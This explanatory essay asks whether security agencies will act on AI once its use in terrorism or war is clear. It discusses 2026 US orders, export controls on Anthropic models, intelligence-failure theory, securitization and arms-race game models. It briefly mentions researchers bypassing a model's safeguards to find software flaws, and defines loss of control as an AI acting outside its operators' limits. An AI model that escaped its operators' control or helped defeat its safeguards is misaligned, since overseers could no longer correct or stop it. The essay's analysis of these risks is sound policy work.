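# Whether national security agencies will act on AI once its use in terrorism or war becomes clear

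## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) has obvious uses in crime, intelligence work and war, and people who study how to govern it disagree about who would take charge if it became dangerous. One common answer is the national security establishment, meaning the defence ministry, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the security police and the officials who coordinate them for a head of government. These institutions have large budgets and routinely plan for the worst. Those who give this answer predict that the agencies will take AI's dangers seriously, and act, once its use in terrorism or war becomes clear.

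The best-known similar prediction appeared in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of the long online essay *Situational Awareness*. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote there that "the national security state will get involved". He expected the United States to have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. He expected an intensifying race, rather than an attack, to prompt this. People who find the prediction that agencies will get involved comforting usually expect them to slow AI development, which is nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner meant.

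So the prediction has two parts, and they can come out differently:

- Does clear use of AI in terrorism or war bring action from the agencies?
- Does that action restrain the technology, or does it speed up an arms race?

"Dangers" also covers several things. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could handle a company losing control of a powerful system, a foreign actor stealing one, and users getting round a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. A terrorist attack that used AI would be direct evidence about the last of these, misuse. It would be weak evidence about loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside the limits its operators set, in a way they cannot readily stop. In his talk *National Security & Defense*, given at a Washington gathering on AI risk, Steve Kelly said that some people he had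 spoken to, even at that event, still doubted loss-of-control scenarios. Agencies could respond strongly to a terrorist attack and still have those doubts.

### Who would have to act

Most of the American entries in the table below are based on two documents that President Trump signed in June 2026. The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mainly with cyber defence. The memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, deals with AI inside the military and intelligence agencies.

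| Body | What it can do about AI | Hold over AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon (Department of War, formerly Defense) | Buys and fields AI; writes the rules for its own autonomous weapons | A customer's: contract terms, cancellation, blacklisting |
| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon | Spies on foreign communications; tests models' hacking ability; helps companies guard against theft | Sets the threshold for special review, but companies join the review by choice |
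| Director of National Intelligence and the CIA | Collect and analyse intelligence on foreign AI; advise the president | A customer's only |
| Homeland Security, through its cyber agency CISA | Orders civilian federal agencies to fix their networks; advises everyone else | None through those orders |
| FBI and the Justice Department | Investigate and prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes | Ordinary criminal law |
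| White House security staff | Coordinate the others; draft orders for the president | Only through what the president signs |
| Commerce Department (an economic ministry) | Controls exports; tests models | Can forbid giving foreigners access to a model |
| Britain: Ministry of Defence, GCHQ, MI5, AI Security Institute | Buy, spy, investigate and test | No power to license models; the institute tests by agreement |
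| China: People's Liberation Army, Ministry of State Security, Ministry of Public Security | Buy, spy and police | Strong: the police ministry co-issued the 2023 rules on public generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration enforces |

The agencies most likely to learn first of an AI-enabled attack have almost no legal power over the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and the law firm A&O Shearman reads the cut as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing.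 Wasil and colleagues complained in 2024 that government testers saw the best models only if companies agreed, and this was still the case two years later.

Agencies can use their buying power to influence companies, but only those that want government business. Under the White House memorandum, agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and any waiver lasts at most a year. The intelligence director has also led a presidential task force on AI since October 2026.

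The strongest American tool, export controls, is held outside the security agencies. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new models (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic, the developer, could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Falcon Internet's *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* (2026) names the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the issuer, but it is a vendor's account and therefore a weak source on this point. A security agency that wants a model off the market therefore has to persuade another department, the president or Congress.

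China's agencies differ in what they protect as well as in their powers. Kelly pointed out that national security there includes the stability of the regime, which makes AI valuable for surveillance and censorship. Chinese limits on AI may therefore have little to do with terrorism or war, so they should not automatically count as evidence for the prediction.

An executive order of September 2026 directs American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), found that the order places no obligations on private parties. The Pentagon's AI office adopted the new term in its name in November and kept its existing programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

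### Four kinds of action

"Acting on AI" can mean any of these:

- **Adoption**: agencies take up AI for their own operations.
- **Defence**: they blunt AI-enabled attacks without limiting AI itself, for instance by patching networks.
- **Restraint**: governments or companies accept limits, binding or voluntary, on building, releasing or using AI, at home or between states.
- **Competitive build-up**: a state expands its AI capabilities to get or stay ahead of a rival. When each side's effort largely drives the other's, the result is an arms race.

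One event in 2026 led to all four. In April Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to around 40 organizations because it judged the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous for wide release. The NSA was among the 40, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This was a striking case of adoption because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had already declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Most organizations with access were using the model to search their own systems for weaknesses, which is defence. The clearinghouse in the 2 June order, through which government and industry are to find software flaws and distribute patches, is also defence. The export controls on Mythos's successors, in force from 12 June to 30 June, were restraint.

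The US government was also building up its AI capabilities in the same weeks. The stated aim of the 5 June memorandum is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described Chinese developers racing to match Mythos, and Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive hacking.

Mythos was only part of the cause. One source told Axios that a plan for Pentagon-led safety testing was in the works before the model appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). The memorandum also addresses older complaints about slow procurement. Still, officials who had seen the same demonstration wanted to use the model, guard against it, withhold it and outdo it, sometimes within a single department.

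Some actions fit more than one category. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presented the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption, while Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) gave equal weight to its measures against foreign theft. Protecting a model from theft is defence, but it also preserves a lead. The export controls count as restraint because they limited a release, but a rule against foreigners can also serve competition.

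Adoption and build-up are the hardest pair to tell apart because the same purchase can be either. The difference is whether the agency would still want the system if its rival stopped. Outsiders rarely know, and the rival has to guess too. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. A planner in Beijing who reads the June memorandum has little reason to treat it as routine adoption.

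### When use is "clear"

The use of AI in an attack or military operation counts as clear when officials publicly accept that the event happened and that it depended materially on AI, and both conditions are harder to meet than they seem.

Attribution is difficult because investigators have to establish both who carried out an attack and whether the attackers relied on an AI model. A bomb site or a damaged server may hold no trace of the model. The evidence is on the attackers' devices or in the developer's logs, and the developer has no logs if the attackers downloaded the model and ran it themselves.

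The question also involves AI's marginal contribution, which is how much more likely, larger or deadlier AI made the attack, compared with what the same people would have managed without it. Terrorists can already do serious harm without AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that most terrorist groups innovate little, since failed experiments waste scarce resources and embarrass them, and that their existing methods kill effectively enough. Developers' safety work concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Yet a commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) notes that explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack, and that no radiological or nuclear one has yet occurred. The most likely AI-assisted attack is therefore probably an ordinary one with some help from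 a chatbot. AI's contribution is also easiest to dispute in that kind of attack, because a sceptic can reply that a search engine would have been enough.

If a group with no trained biologist produced a working pathogen, that reply would be much harder to defend. Most cases will fall somewhere in between, and there is no agreed way to grade them. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, said that formal frameworks, benchmarks and evaluations for terrorist use of frontier models were still missing in August 2026. Stevenson (2025), in *Technology Evolves the Tactics*, thought the full effects might take years to observe.

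The question is harder to answer because the same AI abilities serve both civilian and harmful purposes. The June export controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was right to focus on how much the model added to the tools people already had.

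Secrecy makes it even harder for outsiders to judge. The company said the letter ordering the June suspension gave no details of the security concern, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The NSA's tests for covered models are classified, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice.

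An event can thus be clear to an agency while nobody else knows about it. This affects the second half of the prediction because some kinds of action need more publicity than others. An agency can buy a system, patch a network or start a weapons programme based on a classified report. But a new law restraining companies usually needs legislators and voters who understand the reason for it, so secrecy probably makes restraint a less likely response.

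Public knowledge works through other channels, which political scientists and AI researchers describe with three terms. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the policy agenda. A warning shot is a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Securitization has to be achieved politically, so an attack can happen without leading to such measures.

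In war, unlike in terrorism, the agencies whose reaction is in question may be the ones using the AI, and they choose how much to disclose about it. An officer who sees an AI system work well in battle learns that it is worth having, but may not become more worried about it.

### What would count for and against

For the first part, the best evidence would be an acknowledged attack or operation after which money is moved, powers are used or rules are changed, with officials naming the event as a reason. Renaming an existing office would not count as new action. Agencies can meet deadlines of 30 or 60 days, as the June order required, but legislation is slower, so a year is a fair allowance. If officials accept that AI mattered but a year later have only made speeches or continued existing programmes, that would be evidence against the claim that agencies will act.

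Action taken before any clear use needs to be considered separately. The measures of June 2026 followed a demonstration of capability and a report of weak safeguards, rather than an acknowledged terrorist attack. They are evidence that agencies can act on AI and are not waiting for clear use to do so.

For the second part, restraint should require someone to give something up, as with a blocked release, a halted training run, or a treaty that lets each side check on the other. A limit that lasts counts for more than one that officials lift within three weeks, and voluntary promises count once companies have made sacrifices to keep them. Evidence of an arms race would be rising budgets or loosened safeguards that officials justify by pointing to a rival, and a rival that responds in kind. Adopting AI and defending against it satisfy the first part of the question but don't settle the second.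 Restraint and build-up can also happen together, and then the question is whether the limits apply to the same systems that the build-up is producing.

What officials say they would do, for instance in a survey of national security practitioners, is weaker evidence than what they have done.

Some predictions and commitments already have dates. Aschenbrenner predicts a government AI project by the end of 2028. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that, under a voluntary accord of September 2026, leading American AI companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have complied.

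## Theories of when security agencies respond to a new threat

Social scientists have studied for decades why governments ignore some dangers and react strongly to others. Almost none of that work concerns AI, so applying it to AI requires some extrapolation.

### Warning and surprise

In 1941 American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington predicted most of Japan's diplomatic moves, but the attack on Pearl Harbor still came as a surprise. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the American strategist Roberta Wohlstetter explained this by distinguishing signals, the evidence that pointed to the real attack, from noise, the evidence that pointed elsewhere. Analysts had plenty of signals, but these were scattered among the armed services and mixed with much more noise, and a reasonable person could read most of them several ways. She remarked that a good deal of evidence supported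 "all the wrong interpretations" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). In the foreword to *Pearl Harbor*, the economist Thomas Schelling added that planners suffer from a "poverty of expectations" because they fix on a few familiar dangers, whether or not those are the likely ones.

An agency trying to spot AI-assisted attacks has a similar problem. Large numbers of ordinary users ask models about chemistry and software flaws, and the few who intend harm look much like the rest in the developers' logs. If Wohlstetter is right, agencies will probably respond late, and an inquiry into the first serious attack will find that somebody had the relevant evidence before it happened.

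Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), blamed most major intelligence failures on leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. If he is right, better filtering of noise would not be enough to prevent these failures. His later book *Surprise Attack* (1982) gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but believed he could avert it by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures.

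False alarms make leaders harder to persuade. *Analysis, War, and Decision* reports that the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff had wrongly expected an attack in May and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. AI has had at least one similar episode. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's free chatbots, for fear of misuse, then released it in full nine months later.

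Betts didn't expect reorganization to fix any of these problems, partly because reforms weaken over time. Dujmovic's review of his *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) quotes him as saying that "cognition cannot be altered by legislation".

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared intelligence failures with successes, including a list of unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and 2012. He concluded that preventing an attack requires precise tactical intelligence about it and decision makers who are willing to act on that intelligence. American commanders had useful intelligence before both Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later, but they took it seriously only before Midway.

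Dahl rejected the idea that more imagination is the key, and here he was arguing with the official inquiry into the attacks of September 2001. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, listed imagination first among the government's failures. The commission wanted to turn imagination into a routine with four steps:

1. Think about how a surprise attack might happen.
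2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Build defences, or at least arrange for earlier warning.

Agencies already knew this method from the Cold War. The commission found that they had applied it to al Qaeda's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but hardly at all to other ways the group might attack. AI developers' safety work is similarly biased toward these weapons over other means of attack.

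The commission's own evidence partly supports Dahl. Aviation security analysts had described a "suicide hijacking operation" in 1999 but judged it unlikely, so having imagined the attack made no difference. But the commission also wanted an organization whose job was to work out what signs would indicate such an attack and how to defend against it.

Under Dahl's theory, years of general warnings about AI should change little. A tip about a named group using a particular model could bring action within days if it reached a receptive official, but that action would be limited to arrests, closed accounts or a patched network.

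Dahl has since extended the theory from attacks to pandemics in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*. Although medical surveillance networks, rather than spies, do most of the warning about pandemics, he found the same combination of ineffective strategic warnings, late specific intelligence and unreceptive leaders in the coronavirus crisis as in 2001. The pandemic case is probably the closest parallel to AI in the warning literature, since companies and outside researchers produce much of the evidence about AI's dangers. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. The objection seems useful here because an agency could heed a warning about AI-enabled hacking and ignore one about loss of control in the same briefing.

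Most of this research covers the time before an attack, but the prediction about AI is about what happens afterward. The 9/11 Commission wrote that mobilizing is hardest while a problem seems minor and easier once the danger is evident to all, by which time it may be too late. This is close to the prediction about AI, except that a clear attack can still be too small to prompt a major effort. Before September 2001, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and the commission judged that the threat "had not yet become compelling".

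Even a large attack might not change leaders' minds about AI's other dangers, because leaders of the kind Betts describes could interpret a bombing planned with a chatbot through what they already believed about terrorism.

Governments act when an attack is large enough. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) notes that Pearl Harbor, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the September 2001 attacks and the Hamas attack of 7 October each led to a major military response and war. All of these attacks were devastating, so they don't show how governments would respond to a smaller one. They suggest that governments would first respond to a devastating AI-enabled attack by going after the attackers, and might do nothing about AI itself.

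### Which events change policy

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. It describes three "streams" that flow through government largely independently: problems that officials worry about, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift. Someone with a proposal, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then has a short time to join the three streams before attention moves on.

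Two of his findings matter for AI. A crisis rarely pushes a subject up the agenda by itself; usually it also confirms something people already suspected or follows similar events. And advocates often develop a proposal first, then wait for a problem to attach it to.

The American measures of June 2026 fit this theory rather well. Anthropic's Mythos model created the pressing problem, and a plan for Pentagon-led safety testing was reportedly already in development. So the response to a clear attack would depend heavily on which proposals were ready beforehand. The agencies could expand their existing procurement reforms, patching schemes and voluntary testing, but mandatory licensing would need more preparation.

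Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), asked why some disasters change policy and others fade. His definition of a potential focusing event is stricter than everyday usage. The event has to be:

- sudden and fairly rare;
- harmful, or a sign of greater harm to come;
- concentrated on a particular place or community;
- known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

The last condition is hard to meet in the case of AI. If investigators need eight months to establish that the attackers relied on an AI model, the public will already think of the event as a bombing or a hack.

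Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the policy response depended partly on the amount of damage and partly on whether an organized group was ready to use the event. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers had a safety programme to promote. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

Visible harm also helped prompt action. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill produced pictures that were hard to dispute, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, after more than a decade of deadlock. After the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, by contrast, supporters of nuclear power could reply that the containment had held, and the two entrenched sides kept arguing.

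Organized groups want limits on AI and would try to use an attack to win support for them, but limits also have well-funded opponents. An attack in which AI's contribution was invisible would probably play out like Three Mile Island, while one in which a model plainly shut down a region's hospitals might be more like the *Exxon Valdez*. Birkland's hazards are a poor guide in one respect, because limiting oil tankers doesn't give a rival state a military advantage, and officials will worry that limiting AI would.

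### Who makes agencies change

Kingdon and Birkland explain how leaders come to make decisions, which agencies then have to carry out. Scholars of military and intelligence organizations disagree about what makes those organizations change.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argued that armed forces left to themselves innovate little, prefer offensive plans and guard their independence. They change after a defeat, or when civilian leaders step in because they fear a foreign threat. Those civilians usually lack technical knowledge, so they rely on maverick officers who have it. In his best-known example, British air defence, ministers in the late 1930s pushed the Royal Air Force to spend more on fighters when its leaders preferred bombers.

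Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gave much more of the credit for British air defence to the air force, which had been working on it since the First World War. He thought civilians had mainly sped up the work. He argued that change in peacetime comes from respected senior officers who conclude that war itself is changing. They must also create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting, as Admiral William Moffett did for American naval aviators in the 1920s. Change is slow because the younger officers need time to reach the top. Mavericks seldom help, since they have little standing with their colleagues.

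Amy Zegart doubts that either route works reliably in intelligence agencies. For *Spying Blind* (2007), she counted 340 recommendations for intelligence reform in reports published between 1991 and 2001. The government fully carried out 35 of them and took no action on 268. She blamed the agencies' cultures and routines, presidents and legislators who had little to gain from fighting for reform, and a system of government that gives opponents many chances to block it.

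Posen thinks effective pressure comes from civilians outside the service, Rosen thinks it comes from senior officers inside it, and Zegart thinks it often doesn't come at all. AI makes these theories hard to test because an agency can start using a model within weeks. The NSA was among the first organizations to get Mythos, but Rosen would hardly count that as innovation, by which he means a change in how a service fights. Officers reaching senior rank because of their work with AI would be better evidence for his theory. Political appointees overruling reluctant commanders would support Posen's. Zegart would expect agencies to create new offices in which people go on working much as before.

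All three theories are about how agencies change their own methods, so they mostly concern adoption and defence. None gives much reason to expect an agency to ask for limits on a technology it finds useful. Restraint would probably have to come from civilians, but in Posen's theory civilians step in because they fear a rival, which gives them little reason to hold back.

### When an issue becomes a threat

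Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security* (1998). They largely leave aside whether a given threat is real. In their account, someone with authority, usually a political leader or official, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. They call this declaration a "securitizing move". It succeeds if the relevant audience accepts it enough that leaders could justify breaking rules that normally bind them, for instance by imposing secrecy, conscription or limits on rights, even if they never do so.

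*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* is vague about who the audience is, and later scholars such as Thierry Balzacq criticized that vagueness. For AI, the audience probably depends on the measure. The audience for a classified weapons programme is a few officials and congressional committees who are used to hearing security arguments, and they are easier to persuade than the audience for restraint would be.

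What officials say is under threat, and from whom or what, matters at least as much. If they say that China's AI threatens the nation, the natural exceptional measure is a crash programme. If they say that AI itself threatens everyone, including the Chinese, limits on AI make more sense. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 fits the first framing because its aim is a lasting advantage over adversaries. An AI-enabled attack by a foreign state would strengthen that framing, while an accident involving a domestic company's model would fit the second better.

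Exceptional measures can also affect people who had nothing to do with the threat. According to Dujmovic, Betts warned that unless the government took careful steps beforehand, panic after another dramatic attack would sweep away Americans' devotion to civil liberties in general. The easiest response to terrorists using chatbots might be to monitor everyone's chatbot conversations, which would be action on AI only in a loose sense, and mainly defensive.

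Most of these theories treat a slow or weak response as the danger, while the literature on threat inflation studies how threats get exaggerated. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer's collection *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009) defines threat inflation as attempts by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. The standard example is the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), Chaim Kaufmann argued that public debate failed to correct the claims about Iraqi weapons partly because the administration controlled the intelligence and could choose what to release, and because the press and the opposition didn't challenge it effectively.

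Some of these conditions exist for AI. The NSA's tests of frontier models are classified, officials can point to a powerful rival, and companies may gain if the government believes their models are formidable. The warnings may still be true, but a surge of official activity can't by itself show that agencies have understood the danger, because an inflated threat would also produce one. The surge could even come before AI is clearly used in terrorism or war.

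### What each theory predicts

Few of these writers give a timetable, and the delays below are rough inferences from their arguments and cases.

| Theory | Trigger | Expected delay | Likely action on AI | Observation that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wohlstetter: signals and noise | An attack that makes earlier signals obvious | Until the attack, then days | Defence: pooling of intelligence | Agencies pick out the first serious AI plot from scattered, ambiguous evidence |
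| Betts: disbelieving leaders | A shock that overturns leaders' beliefs | Long before the shock, short after it | Reorganization that later decays | Leaders take costly steps on a warning that contradicts their beliefs |
| Dahl: specific warning and receptive leaders | A precise warning that reaches a willing official | Days to weeks | Defence: stopping the particular plot | General warnings alone bring costly preventive measures |
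| 9/11 Commission: failure of imagination | Danger that is evident to all | Until a major attack, unless imagination is routine | Large mobilization, possibly too late | A small attack is enough to bring a major effort |
| Kingdon: policy windows | A pressing problem or political shift, plus a ready proposal | Weeks to months, after which the window closes | Whatever is ready, such as testing or procurement reform | A major measure passes that nobody had prepared or promoted |
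| Birkland: focusing events | Sudden, visible harm and an organized group to exploit it | About a year for a law | Restraint if AI's role is obvious, otherwise relief and argument | Lasting limits follow an attack whose AI role emerged slowly |
| Posen: civilian intervention | Civilian leaders fear a foreign threat | Months to a few years | Adoption or build-up, imposed from above | Services transform themselves while civilians show no interest |
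| Rosen: change from within | Senior officers conclude that war is changing | Up to a generation in peacetime | Adoption through new careers and doctrine | Outsiders impose a new way of fighting and it takes hold within a few years |
| Zegart: failure to adapt | Nothing reliable | Years, or never | New offices, little new behaviour | Within a year agencies change promotions and information-sharing, and the changes last |
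| Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde: securitization | An audience accepts that AI, or a rival's AI, threatens survival | Short once the audience accepts | Build-up if the threat is a rival, restraint if it is AI itself | Governments take exceptional measures that nobody justified as a matter of survival |
| Threat inflation | Officials or companies benefit from alarm and control the evidence | None; it can precede clear use | Build-up or new powers beyond what the evidence supports | Independent analysts with full access confirm the official claims |

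## Why recognizing a danger can lead to restraint or to an arms race

How officials respond once they accept that AI is dangerous depends on what they expect other countries to do. A government that wants limits on AI may still build up its own because it fears that a rival will ignore them. A clear use of AI in terrorism or war could make such a buildup more likely if it convinces officials that AI wins battles, or less likely if it convinces them that AI causes disasters.

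### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that one state's precautions can threaten others even if nobody wants a war. Bars on windows alarm only burglars, but the large navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also seize German trade and colonies. Germany's fleet alarmed Britain in turn.

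Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next build-up is smaller still, and the race tapers off. If attack is cheaper, both sides have reason to build offensive forces and, in a crisis, to strike first.

The other variable is whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. If they do, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons, and an aggressor gives warning when it buys offensive ones. Jervis admitted that the line is often hard to draw. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its advancing troops.

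Together the variables give four possible situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises tend to become wars | The dilemma remains, but both states may be able to feel safe at once |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; aggressors give warning | Doubly stable |

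AI seems to belong in the top row of Jervis's table, where offense and defense are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws for defenders to patch can also find them for attackers to exploit, and a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. Jervis found some reassurance in the time it takes to buy offensive weapons, which gives other states a chance to respond, but a government could switch a model from patching to hacking in an afternoon. Some measures are still plainly defensive and shouldn't alarm anyone, such as patching one's own networks or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

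It is much less clear whether AI favors attackers or defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a plausible reason, which is that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. For hacking, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that anyone can define a single balance, because the term can refer to the extent of damage, the effort involved, or how tempting it is to attack. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance unclear and often contentious.

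Governments act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they have often been wrong. Bismarck's quick, easy victories persuaded European leaders that attackers had the advantage, so they spent heavily on arms and rushed to strike first in 1914. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Britain and France then expected defence to keep that advantage, while Germany worked out how to overcome it. A clear use of AI in terrorism or war could lead officials to overestimate attack again, because a successful AI-enabled attack is far more visible than the attacks AI helped defenders stop.

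Jervis also stressed how much a state stands to lose if it holds back and its rival doesn't. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see whether a troublemaker posed a serious threat because it was an island, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, could not. A government that expects an AI lead to be small and temporary can likewise wait, but one that expects the first very powerful system to settle the contest for good will be reluctant to wait for proof of what its rival is doing.

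The security dilemma doesn't explain every rivalry. If two governments want incompatible things, reassurance won't help much. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise at realizing that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

### A worked example

Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build. The simple game below includes that fourth possibility, using numbers invented to illustrate the logic.

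Suppose two states each choose whether to race or show restraint. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth *a*, and its rival loses *a*. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. Each state that races also adds a probability *p* of a disaster in which both states lose *D*. Let *a* be 4 and *p* be 0.1. The table shows the expected result for one of the states.

| | *D* = 30, each racer adds risk | *D* = 50, each racer adds risk | *D* = 50, a second racer adds no risk |
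| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, rival restrains | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| It restrains, rival races | −7 | −9 | −9 |
| Both race | −6 | −10 | −5 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival shows restraint, racing gives 1 instead of 0, and if the rival races, it gives −6 instead of −7. So both race and get −6, although both would have got 0 if they had shown restraint.

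In general, a state that races improves its relative position by *a* and adds *pD* to its own expected losses, whatever its rival does. It holds back only if *pD* is greater than *a*, so *D* must exceed *a*/*p*. Here that threshold is 4/0.1, or 40. In the second column *D* is 50, so both states hold back.

Now suppose that a clear use of AI changes what officials believe:

- If it proves AI's military value and doubles *a*, the threshold rises to 80. States that were holding back at *D* = 50 begin to race.
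- If it proves the danger and doubles *p*, the threshold falls to 20. States that were racing at *D* = 30 stop.
- If it doubles both, the threshold stays at 40 and nobody changes course.

A successful military operation would mostly raise *a*. A terrorist attack might raise *p*, but only if officials think their own racing contributes to the risk. If the terrorists used a foreign model that anyone could download, American officials could be alarmed and still see no reason to slow American developers. An attack could also convince them that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, which would raise *D*.

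The third column changes one assumption, so that the probability of disaster is *p* as soon as one side races and does not rise if the other joins. If the rival holds back, holding back is still the better choice (0 versus −1). If the rival races, the risk is already present and holding back only means falling behind, so racing is better (−5 versus −9). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable when *D* exceeds *a*/*p*. Jervis called this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who would all prefer to share a stag but will chase a rabbit if they suspect that someone else is about to.

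Each state's choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it puts that chance above 80% (the general formula is *a*/*pD*). If *p* doubles, the threshold falls to 40%. If *a* doubles instead, the state should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will. At the original 80% threshold, inspections that raised each state's confidence from 60% to 90% would turn a race into mutual restraint without changing either state's aims.

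Which version better fits AI probably depends on the danger. For misuse, each poorly guarded frontier model is another that a terrorist might steal, so every participant in the race adds risk. Loss of control might take only one system, and officials who believe that are likely to say that somebody will build it anyway.

Unlike the players in this game, states meet repeatedly, and Jervis noted that repetition makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. States may also disagree about the numbers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. One government might then restrain itself while the other still saw an advantage in racing.

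### A model of racing and safety

In the worked example, states can't choose how carefully they race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let them do so, in a model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
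2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

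Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice, in three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows the capabilities of all the teams.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly has a slightly better chance of winning, but it also runs more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/*en*, capped at 1. If teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risk.

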